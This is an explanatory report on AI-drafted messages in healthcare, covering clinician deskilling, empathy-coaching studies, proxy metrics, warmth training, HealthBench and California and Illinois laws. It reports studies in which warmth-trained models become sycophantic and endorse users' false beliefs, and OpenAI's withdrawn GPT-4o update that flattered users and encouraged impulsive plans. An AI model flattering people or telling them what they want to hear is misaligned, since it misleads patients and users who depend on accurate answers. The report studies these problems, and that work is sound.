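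AI drafting would probably harm skill more than AI in colonoscopy does, because a clinician who uses it gives up more practice. In colonoscopy, AI helps the doctor look, but the doctor still steers the camera and examines the whole bowel, whereas a drafting tool does the writing itself.

Other differences suggest less harm. The Polish doctors had AI for about half of their examinations, while clinicians in most hospital trials used between 12 and 25 percent of the AI drafts and wrote the other replies themselves. Many replies never took much relational skill. The Boston oncologists' replies averaged 34 words, and a nurse loses no relational skill by no longer typing "Yes, I will send!"

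Colonoscopy and communication differ most in how skill can be measured. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, and researchers have linked detection rates to later cancers. The nearest equivalent for a condolence message is an empathy rating, which can stay high even as the model does more of the writing.

### How drafting could wear down relational skill

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose a skill, from what they call upskilling inhibition, in which trainees never acquire it because AI removes the chances to learn it. Their review lists communication with patients among the abilities at risk from both.

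The simplest way to lose a skill is to practice it less. The review quotes a prediction from an anesthesiology paper that manual skill will "atrophy as practitioners become reliant upon an automated system". The skill of finding words for a frightened person may atrophy in the same way, and some clinicians would lose far more practice than the averages suggest. Stanford's gastroenterology nurses used 45 AI drafts each in five weeks, while physicians in the same department used about one.

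AI drafting also weakens the feedback that a clinician gets from patients. A doctor who writes something clumsy and gets a hurt reply learns not to write it again. If the model wrote the sentence, the patient is reacting to the model's wording, and the doctor may not even remember approving it. When a patient thanks her, she can't tell whether they liked the two lines she added or the model's paragraph above them.

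Trainees have the most to lose, because they have not yet learned the skills that AI drafts would replace. Natali and colleagues quote a clinician from an interview study who argued that expertise comes from the number and difficulty of the cases a person handles, so a tool that lightens the load also removes the training. A pathology paper in the same review adds that easy cases matter too, because future specialists need to know the ordinary ones. A resident who has edited a hundred drafts about test results may face her first very bad result without having had to decide how to begin.

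Finally, judging text is a different skill from writing it. Natali and colleagues describe doctors moving into an oversight role in which they approve what the AI recommends. Recognizing that a letter is kind is much easier than writing a kind one, just as most people can hear that a singer is off key without being able to sing. The difference matters most in conversation, because when a patient starts crying in the consulting room, the doctor has no draft to judge and must find the words right away. However, the worry about bedside manner depends on whether writing messages keeps people in practice for speaking, which is an open question.

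These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence behind them is almost all opinion. The systematic part of the review covers 22 papers. Six are interview studies about what people expect from AI, ten are conceptual reviews, and the rest are shorter reviews, an essay and opinion pieces. Seven of the 22 raise concerns about communication or the relationship with patients, but none of these measured how well clinicians communicate before and after using AI.

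Most of these papers were also about a different technology. A 2016 paper, for example, warned that doctors would focus on a diagnostic tool's output during a visit when they should be attending to the patient. A tool that drafts messages between visits doesn't cause that distraction. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that most existing accounts are speculative or fragmented, and that interpersonal skills are hard to quantify.

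### AI that suggests words as people write

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from peer support. For *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022), Sharma, Lin and colleagues recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online platform for mental health peer support, to reply to ten real posts each. They gave 139 randomly chosen participants access to HAILEY, a tool that suggested additions and replacements once the participant had begun a reply. It might suggest changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" The other 161 wrote without it.

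Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with HAILEY 46.9 percent of the time and those written without it 37.4 percent of the time, with the rest tied. An automatic scorer rated expressed empathy at 1.77 with the tool and 1.48 without it on a scale from 0 to 6, a 19.6 percent increase. The increase was 38.9 percent among people who said they found such replies hard to write.

The trial shows that AI can improve what people write while they are using it. Sharma and colleagues scored only replies that participants wrote with HAILEY available, and did not then test them without it. About 70 percent of participants felt more confident afterward, but that doesn't show that they would write better alone.

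Both groups in the HAILEY study had a short lesson on empathy before they started. The people who wrote alone scored 1.48, while the original TalkLife replies to the same posts scored 1.11. That gap of 0.37 is larger than the 0.29 that HAILEY added. Some of it reflects who volunteers for a study about supporting others, but a brief lesson may help about as much as a permanent assistant, and people keep what they learned when the software is off.

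HAILEY also differs from the hospital tools in that the supporter writes first and the AI edits. This should protect skill, because she still has to find her own words. Under 3 percent of participants relied on it completely, consulting it for every post and always using what it offered.

*AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) describes a similar idea for hotline volunteers, who sometimes freeze and end a conversation when it becomes too dark. The psychologist Amit Goldenberg suggests that AI could offer them supportive wording at that moment. His study compared comforting reinterpretations of unpleasant events by ChatGPT and by ordinary participants, and ChatGPT's were better than 80 percent of the human ones. Despite the headline, the study did not involve helping caregivers. For a volunteer who would otherwise hang up, suggested wording is clearly better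 than none, whatever its effect on her skill.

### AI as a practice partner and coach

Trainees can also use AI to practice without a real patient. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, ran a 75-minute online session with 94 novice counselors. Each counselor had a ten-minute text chat with a simulated patient, practiced with a second for 20 minutes, then had a final ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could also read AI feedback on each message they had sent, with an explanation and an alternative reply. Software then classified every message in the first and final chats.

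| Share of the counselor's messages showing | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Good reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

The gains in reflection and questions with feedback were statistically significant. The falls in empathy and poor suggestions after practice alone were also significant. The other changes could be chance. The gap between the groups on empathy was 15 points, or 0.72 standard deviations.

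The most interesting result here is that people became less empathetic by practicing. Louie and colleagues think the counselors were learning from how the simulated patients reacted. The patients resisted suggestions, so the counselors made fewer bad ones. But the patients responded much the same to warm and cold messages, so the counselors who practiced alone became less warm.

A doctor answering portal messages rarely finds out whether a kind phrase helped, so writing hundreds of them may have taught her little. If so, AI drafts take away less learning than the "use it or lose it" argument assumes, and hospitals should try to protect or add feedback. However, the evidence comes from one short session with beginners, and doctors learn a lot from patients they see in person.

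The group that practiced alone also became significantly more confident in its listening skills while its empathy fell, so it is hard to rely on studies that only use self-ratings. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot*, Müller, Lemberg and colleagues (2026) had 162 students in Berlin each rehearse one difficult conversation, such as telling a heavy smoker that he has lung cancer. The students' ratings of how prepared they felt rose from 5.89 to 6.83 out of 10, but the study had no control group and did not assess whether they spoke to patients any better. In *Large language model–based simulated patient training for heart failure palliative care communication*, Kishikawa, Morita and Kodera (2026) tested a similar tool with physicians in a small pilot in Tokyo, also with no comparison group and with self-rated ability as the outcome.

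*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for coaching. The researchers asked 968 American adults to support an AI partner in three text conversations about a trouble such as a lost job or a death in the family. Between conversations, each participant got either nothing, two short videos of a human coach, personal feedback from an AI coach, or both. The researchers scored every conversation for three helpful habits (drawing the person out, validating feelings and showing understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings).

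They then counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could explain. The share was 21.6 percent with the AI coach, 26.3 percent with the coach and videos, 9.0 percent with the videos alone, and 2.9 percent with nothing. The participants wrote the later conversations themselves, so the gains are in their own writing, which Sharma and colleagues did not test.

The coach and the scorer were both language models that used similar ideas about good listening, so part of the gain may come from participants learning what the scorer rewarded. In a follow-up experiment, human raters also tended to find the higher-scoring conversations more empathic, which partly addresses this concern. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted beyond the session, and their participants were members of the public, not nurses or doctors.

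They also found that how empathetic people considered themselves was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. Many participants felt for their partner and still gave unsolicited advice. A caring clinician may therefore need help with the words, which favors some use of AI. But if caring alone doesn't produce the words, a clinician who stops practicing can't rely on it to restore the skill.

The design of the tool therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses AI. Louie and colleagues cite studies in which live suggestions distracted learners and sometimes left them worse off once the suggestions stopped. Their system gives feedback only after the learner has sent a message, as a human supervisor would. Hospital drafting tools instead provide a finished reply before the clinician has thought of one.

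### A study that would settle it

Nobody has yet measured whether clinicians who use AI drafts become worse at writing or speaking to patients without them. A trial could measure this by randomly assigning clinicians to one of three conditions for a year: no drafts, drafts as hospitals now provide them, or a tool that comments on a reply only after the clinician has written it. At least half of the clinicians should be trainees, since they may never learn the skill.

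The study has to measure how clinicians perform without AI. At the start and every few months, each clinician would answer a set of realistic messages with the tool off and hold a recorded conversation with an actor playing a patient who is getting bad news. Patients would rate both without knowing which study group the clinician was in or when the test took place. The conversation would test whether any loss in writing spreads to speech. The researchers should test everyone while the tools are still in daily use, as in Poland, and again a few months after removing them, as in Norway. The later test would distinguish a loss of skill, which would persist after removal, from a lapse of attention, which would not.

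The trial would have to be much larger than the ones hospitals have run so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.3, which is small but worth knowing about, takes about 180 clinicians per group. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, adjusting for each person's starting score cuts that number by 36 percent, to about 115 per group, or 345 across three groups. The San Diego study had 52 volunteers in two groups, enough to detect only a difference of about 0.8. Several hospitals would have to join, but they would lose little by going without drafts for a year, because the drafts have saved little time.

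A cheaper study could use records that hospitals already have. The quarter of Stanford's answered messages that came without a draft, such as those from a proxy, are comparable to the colonoscopies done without AI in the Polish study. Raters could score replies to such messages from before and after the tool was introduced, without knowing which were which. Researchers could then check whether the replies of the heaviest users of drafts had changed the most.

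Such a study would share the Polish study's weaknesses, including changes in workload and in the kinds of patients who write. But the messages are real, and some are hard to answer. For example, a doctor may have to reply without a draft to a daughter writing as proxy for her dying parent.

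## What developers measure and train for

A year-long trial of clinicians' own writing would be slow and expensive, and companies that build drafting tools have quicker measures. They can ask readers to rate a draft for empathy, count how many of its words the clinician kept, or check whether users pressed thumbs up. Each is a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the actual goal. A hospital wants patients to get the right care in time and to feel that someone has understood them, but logs don't record whether either happens.

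### How a proxy becomes the target

An empathy rating can be a good proxy for careful listening until developers use it to choose between versions of a system. Among doctors who write their own replies, a high rating may well go with careful listening, because both take attention. But suppose a company tests ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest rating. That prompt may produce the most careful replies, or it may just add a paragraph of sympathy to every reply, and the company can't tell which from the rating. After several rounds of this, the ratings have gone up but may have little to do with listening any more. The principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

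### The share of words a clinician keeps

If a doctor sends a draft almost unchanged, the draft was presumably good, and a vendor can calculate how much she kept from its own logs. In the summer of 2024, UC Davis Health in California piloted an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the vendor's formula:

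share kept = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the final text)

The same formula could score replies to patients. Suppose the draft reply to the chemotherapy patient with a fever, from the earlier example, tells her to "rest at home and call if it lasts", and the doctor replaces those eight words with "go to the emergency department now for tests". The table shows what the vendor would record for a 40-word draft, and for the same draft with 120 words of harmless sympathy and explanation added.

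| What the doctor does | 40-word draft | 160-word draft |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the 8 unsafe words | 80% kept | 95% kept |
| Misses the mistake and sends the draft | 100% kept | 100% kept |
| Replaces the 8 words and deletes the 120 extra ones | does not apply | −220% |

Both drafts have the same mistake and the same correction, but the longer one scores 15 points higher. A developer could get those points just by making drafts wordier. The problem in the second row is worse, because the draft scores highest when the doctor's review fails completely.

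The third row shows that length pays only if doctors leave the padding in, as they mostly did in the Boston simulation.

At UC Davis, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with the scribe in two months. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes (12.7 percent), none of them in dermatology, obstetrics or endocrinology. The physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words in those 960 notes and left 143 of them (14.9 percent) unedited.

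The physicians also checked 356 drafts for errors. They found an omission in 18 percent and something the software had made up in 11.5 percent, and they judged that 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. If the 143 unedited notes had such errors at the same rate, about eight went into patients' records with one. Physicians probably left the more accurate notes unedited, so the real number may be lower, but the vendor's formula counts all 143 as perfect.

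Differences between specialties are another reason to doubt the formula. The ear, nose and throat doctors found no safety problem in any of the 26 notes they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words. Family doctors changed 8.3 percent, and some of their notes had serious faults. Only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part, and they may have been fussier about wording, which would itself be a good reason not to treat heavy editing as a sign of unsafe drafts.

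Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, because a sudden change could mean that the software has got worse or that physicians have stopped paying attention. Using the figure as a warning sign is safer than making it a goal.

### Comparing drafts with what clinicians wrote

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth built a more careful version of the same idea in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026). They collected 146,000 patient portal messages, each paired with a clinician's reply, from primary care at a rural health system. They trained models on 144,000 of these pairs and tested drafts against clinicians' replies to 700 other messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

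Their score estimates how much a clinician would have to change. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a judge model looks for matching content in the AI draft. If a sentence has no match, the clinician would have had to add it. Anything left over in the draft is text she would have had to delete. Two numbers follow. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and precision is the share of the draft that she would have kept. The score, called F1, combines them:

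F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the clinician wrote four sentences and a ten-sentence draft matched two of them, recall is 0.5, precision is 0.2 and F1 is about 0.29. Adding ten sentences of padding would cut precision to 0.1 and F1 to about 0.17. Padding a draft therefore lowers its F1, but may not lower its score under the vendor's formula.

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the team interprets as about a quarter less editing. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that neither a person nor a model could score very high. The hospital does not use AI drafts on live messages, so these figures only predict how much editing the drafts would save.

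The researchers also sorted every sentence into themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and treatment plans. The table shows how often replies contained some of these themes. The three models are small, open ones that a hospital can run on its own computers.

| Theme | Clinicians' replies | Models without extra training | Models after theme-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
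| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Without extra training, the models almost never asked questions and told nearly everyone what was wrong and what to do about it. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

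The team scored how well the themes in a draft matched those in the clinician's reply. On the partly synthetic messages, the specially trained models scored 0.99 for empathy. Special training raised the score from 0.17 to 0.79 for questions about symptoms and from 0.08 to 0.49 for questions about medication.

The 0.99 theme score measures only whether both replies contain an empathetic sentence, so a model that always adds one will score very well when clinicians nearly always do too. On the stricter measure, the same trained models reproduced only about 30 percent of the content of the clinicians' empathetic sentences.

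The improvement in questions is more encouraging. Models trained to imitate the 144,000 real exchanges still asked about symptoms in only 2 percent of replies. They improved when the researchers made pairs of better and worse replies around the themes and trained the models to prefer the better ones. A developer who measured only tone would have missed the gap in questions.

This score also treats one clinician's reply as the right answer. If the clinician overlooked an urgent symptom and the draft caught it, the draft loses points.

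Physicians can avoid that problem by judging drafts directly. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two primary care physicians at Ohio State reviewed 201 drafts that GPT-3.5 had written for real patient messages. They noted each draft's strengths and weaknesses in five parts of good medical communication.

| Part of communication | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a weakness |
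|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 | 35 |
| Setting out next steps | 73 | 39 |
| Giving information | 43 | 89 |
| Gathering information | 43 | 60 |
| Responding to emotion | 9 | 17 |

The drafts did well at courtesy but badly at most tasks that need judgment. For example, one patient who asked about donating a kidney got information about donating blood. The first and last rows are consistent because rapport here mostly means phrases like "I appreciate your update", which suit almost any message, while responding to emotion requires noticing that a particular patient is anxious.

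Although 73 percent of all drafts had at least one weakness, the reviewers would still have used part of 56.5 percent of the drafts for general messages and 45.2 percent of those for clerical ones. The share of drafts that clinicians use is therefore a poor guide to quality, as Lee and colleagues point out. It was also a poor guide to whether the hospital's physicians wanted the tool. Of the six in the pilot, two dropped out early and the other four voted against adopting it. These results are for GPT-3.5 working without the clinic notes, so a current model with the full chart should give better information.

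### A template that readers like

Most headlines about kind chatbots rely on a proxy, empathy ratings. To study what leads to high ratings, Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten ways to express empathy, such as restating what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice, asking a question or sharing a similar experience. They marked where each occurred in 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human replies to people seeking support on Reddit.

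Most AI replies followed the same template. They sometimes opened with "I'm so sorry to hear that", then restated the problem and told the person that their feelings made sense. Advice and information came next, alternating with more comfort. In the first batch, the template matched 83 to 90 percent of replies from three models and 40 percent of replies from people with a background in psychology. Because the team had built the template on that batch, they tested it on a second one with newer models and different writers. It matched 60 to 83 percent of the AI replies and 6 percent of those by Reddit users. Where it matched an AI reply, it usually covered more than 80 percent of the text.

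Readers of the first batch rated the AI replies higher for empathy, at 4.14 to 4.20 on average against 3.71 for the human ones. They evidently did not mind the formula, and people use formulas too, in sympathy cards for example. But each rating covers only one reply. A patient with a long illness who writes to her clinic every week may recognize the pattern by the tenth message, and a developer who checks only ratings of single replies would miss this.

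The template also leaves out three of the ten tactics: asking questions, offering help and sharing one's own experience. Models in the first batch asked a question in 1 to 11 percent of their replies. It makes sense for software not to claim personal experience, but a clinic can ask questions and offer help. Developers who train for higher ratings have no obvious reason to restore these tactics, since the template already gets higher ratings without them.

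### Training for warmth

Many developers now train models to sound warm, on the assumption that tone and accuracy are separate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that assumption on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions to GPT-4o, which were to validate the user's feelings and preserve every factual detail.

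Researchers asked the original and warm versions of the models general knowledge questions, questions built around common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions. The warm models made more mistakes on every set. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, and the increase was larger when the user disclosed feelings or beliefs.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
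|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and deference or admiration for the model | 5.2 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 is the better summary because it is the average across models and question sets.

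Training for warmth itself seems to have made the models perform worse. To check whether any extra training would do the same, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These versions did about as well as the original models or better. Reply length did not explain the difference either. The researchers suggest that people soften hard truths when they want to be kind, so a model that learns a kind style from human writing may also learn to soften them.

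According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models correctly identify the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response". A frightened patient who has read the tip online might ask about it.

A developer could easily overlook this damage. All but the smallest warm model did as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer tracking warmth and the usual benchmarks would see warmth rise and the benchmark scores stay flat, and would probably release the model.

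Hospitals such as UW Health prompt models to be warm, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested that approach too. Prompting caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than training, but when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. The tests used questions with clear right answers and models that are now old, and no doctor checked the replies. Newer models may be better at combining warmth with accuracy, especially if developers train them on examples of people disagreeing kindly, as the researchers recommend.

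### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Training on user approval caused the best-known failure of this kind. OpenAI adjusts a finished model partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies using several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated GPT-4o reached all users on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

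OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT‑4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it released the update because of the good results. It had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

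OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only one of these changes, so the episode doesn't prove that user approval alone makes a model worse. But it shows how approval can mislead a company when both its user tests and its training reward depend on it, since the users who tried the update liked the flattery that made it bad.

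A patient's approval could mislead a hospital in the same way. One of the Ohio State drafts agreed to a blood test that the patient had requested, when the doctor should have asked more questions first. That patient would probably have given the draft a thumbs up. A hospital sends far fewer messages than ChatGPT, so it might take much longer to notice its drafts drifting toward agreement with patients.

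OpenAI says it will now hold back a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if user tests look good, and has added sycophancy to its checks. It has also promised to give more weight to people who try a model and dislike something they can't yet measure, which may be the more useful change.

### Editing the clinician's own words

A model may change the substance of a reply while improving its tone. One remedy is to have the clinician supply the substance. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Generation to Collaboration*, using 163 messages from Mayo Clinic patients whose prostates had been removed because of cancer. Models rewrote the doctors' replies, which averaged 66 words, to sound more empathetic, and the researchers checked whether the rewrites kept the medical facts.

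They again used recall and precision. Recall is the share of the doctor's facts that the edited reply kept, and precision is the share of its facts that came from the doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.92 on recall and 0.91 on precision. Three smaller models lost about a fifth of the doctors' facts, and between 21 and 25 percent of the facts in their edits had no basis in the original. People who checked a sample of the flagged errors found some false alarms, so the true error rates are somewhat lower.

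Two urologists read 163 edits that one of the smaller models had made with a simple prompt and flagged 32 of them. In 13 of these, the model had added a follow-up visit or test that the doctor had not suggested. Another 11 contained assumptions or medical inaccuracies. The rest gave unwanted advice, false reassurance or needless cause for fear. In one edit, the model told a patient that a seat with more cushioning could help.

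When the prompt changed from "empathic" to "extreme empathic", Gemini kept the doctors' facts but added more invented ones, especially when the original reply was short. Its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.78, while its recall held steady. Short replies are common in patient portals, so a model that treats them as incomplete will often make this error.

A stricter prompt that forbade such additions did better, with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.93. This is the paper's best result, but it comes from only the 14 questions that a doctor could answer without the patient's records. The other 149 needed the records, and a hospital would most want the doctor's facts to stay intact in those messages.

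The measures have limits too. Language models judged the empathy, and they agreed only moderately with three patients who rated some of the same replies. Patients also liked the rewrites by Barone and colleagues, who measured how close each one stayed to the physician's meaning. The best scored 0.93 out of 1. They acknowledge that this kind of measure doesn't catch a wrong dose, because a sentence recommending 50 mg is nearly identical to one recommending 5 mg.

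Even a perfectly faithful edit preserves the doctor's mistakes. If she forgot to tell the patient to come in, the edit leaves that out too and still gets a perfect score. Although the edited replies sounded warmer in general, they sometimes lost references to earlier conversations, which made them sound less like they came from a doctor who knew the patient. The doctor also has to write the reply and then reread it after editing, so a hospital can't expect this arrangement to save much time.

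### Grading against physicians' criteria

The other alternative is to replace the single rating with a list of things a good answer must do. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, on themes including emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) counts 262 physicians from 60 countries.

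Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score is the points a reply earns divided by the positive points available. Suppose physicians wrote these criteria for the chemotherapy patient with a fever:

- tells her to get emergency care now: +10
- asks about other symptoms, such as shaking: +5
- explains why a fever matters during chemotherapy: +3
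- acknowledges that she is worried: +2
- advises her to wait and see: −8

A kind, clear reply that tells her to rest and wait scores 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 out of 20. A blunt reply that only sends her to the emergency department scores 10. Readers would probably rate the first reply higher for empathy. The method can also penalize omissions, which were the problem in the most dangerous Boston drafts, and it gives credit for the questions that models in the Dartmouth study rarely asked.

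When there are thousands of replies to score, a language model usually grades them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI health summaries, had GPT-4.1 grade each criterion in a separate request. It also compared GPT-4.1's grades with 6,200 judgments by physicians and found an average F1 of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare models over thousands of conversations, but not to certify a single reply.

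In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers, and the grading criteria often failed to catch them. Clinicians judged that many of these errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the criteria missed most. A criterion such as "recommends the right antibiotic" is still satisfied if the reply gives ten times the right dose, and physicians, who write the criteria in advance, can't list every possible mistake. Checking answers against outside medical sources caught some of the errors the criteria missed, but it also raised flags on the original answers.

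Averages can also hide rare failures. In the 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than their averages, and the unreliable areas included emergencies and requests for missing information. Models have improved quickly since. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored above physician-written answers in all five of OpenAI's categories, and that its rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71 percent in two months.

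OpenAI wrote the benchmark, builds the models and publishes the scores. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies, and their comments become new criteria. This steady supply makes the test harder to game than thumbs-up ratings, but models can still learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers. Longer answers, for example, have more chances to meet them, and OpenAI's later benchmark for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters.

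HealthBench also grades what a model writes, which may differ from what a clinician sends to the patient. A hospital could get closer to measuring what it wants by using its own appointment records to find messages that turned out to be urgent, then comparing how many hours passed before somebody saw the patient with and without AI drafts. That would take longer than counting words, but adding padding or sympathy to a draft would not improve the result.

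## The California disclosure law and the Illinois therapy law

Two American state laws bear most directly on AI-written messages. California's law, usually called AB 3030 after its bill number, governs whether patients are told that AI wrote a message to them. Illinois's law determines whether AI may take part in therapy conversations. Neither law requires hospitals to track how long urgent messages wait for an answer, though a hospital could do so.

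### What California requires

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) has applied since January 2025. It covers health facilities, clinics, and solo and group physician practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages containing "patient clinical information", which means information about a patient's health status. Scheduling, billing and other clerical matters don't count as clinical information.

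That boundary is not always clear. "We can see you on Thursday" is a scheduling message, but if it answers a chemotherapy patient with a fever, it also conveys a clinical judgment that Thursday is soon enough. A message that only consoles may contain no clinical information, so a hospital that had a model write to a widower about his wife's death could argue that the law didn't apply.

Each covered message must carry a notice that generative AI produced it. The notice must appear prominently at the top of a letter or email and stay on display throughout an online chat or video. In an audio message, it must be spoken at the start and again at the end. The message must also explain clearly how to reach a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) expects the law's emphasis on human involvement to help patients avoid "doom loops", presumably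 automated replies that never lead to a person.

Facilities and clinics that break the law face the state's existing licensing enforcement, and physicians answer to the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board. The section sets no fine of its own. It also doesn't regulate what the message says, as a commentary on LexBlog points out, so a reply that gives dangerous advice but carries a correct notice complies.

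AB 3030 does not cover most therapists in private practice, because the practices it lists are physicians' practices. It would probably not help Declan, the Los Angeles man who watched his therapist type his words into ChatGPT.

### The exemption for messages that someone has reviewed

AB 3030 does not require the notice or the contact instructions if a message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Every hospital drafting tool described so far includes this review, so an ordinary AI draft that a doctor or nurse opens and sends needs neither.

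The law defines "clinic", "physician's office" and even "artificial intelligence", but not "read and reviewed". Several things are missing:

- how much attention counts as review, and whether the reviewer has to open the chart
- whether the reviewer has to know the patient or be responsible for her care
- whether anyone has to record that the review took place
- whether the review has to come before the message goes out, though the legislature surely meant that

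A doctor who spends ten seconds on a draft therefore gets the same exemption from the notice requirement as one who reads the chart first. A regulator could check the logs, but they record only that someone opened the draft. A nurse's review is also enough to remove the requirement, yet the enforcement clause for individuals mentions only physicians.

Lawmakers added the exemption late, in the amendments of June 2024. An earlier draft, LegiScan's *Bill Text*, required a notice on responses that tools generate "for health care providers to communicate with patients", which describes hospital drafting software quite well. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* lists the exemption but also describes another rule, apparently left over from an earlier version. That rule would have required a reviewed message to carry a notice that AI generated it and a human reviewed it.

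This was close to the line that San Diego's software already added to drafts by default, and it would have been a better rule. The bill's author, Assemblymember Calderon, had argued for the bill because "patients struggle to understand who they are communicating with", and a patient who receives a reviewed draft with no notice still has that problem.

According to Mondaq's *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, state medical associations supported the exemption because they feared that, without it, providers would be discouraged from using AI and lose the time it saves. Their argument is now weaker, because hospital trials found little or no time saved and an AI label barely lowered patients' ratings at Duke.

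A stronger argument for the exemption is that if most replies begin with a model's draft and each carries a notice, patients will learn to skip it, as they skip the confidentiality warning at the bottom of an email. If only unreviewed messages carry the notice, patients can take it to mean that no clinician has read the message. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each draft.

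Clinics can qualify for the exemption with a quick click, and even careful review can miss a draft's mistakes. Patients who see no notice may therefore overestimate how carefully someone checked the message.

### What Illinois prohibits

Both chambers of the Illinois General Assembly unanimously passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 1, 2025. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, argued for the law in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), citing a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

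The Act sorts the work around therapy into three categories.

| Category | Examples in the Act | Can a therapist use AI for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Scheduling, billing, drafting messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice | Yes |
| Supplementary support | Keeping records and therapy notes, looking for trends in anonymized data, organizing referrals | Yes, but with written consent if AI assists where a session is recorded or transcribed |
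| Therapeutic communication | Reflecting a client's feelings, giving guidance, setting treatment goals, offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress | AI may not do this directly with clients |

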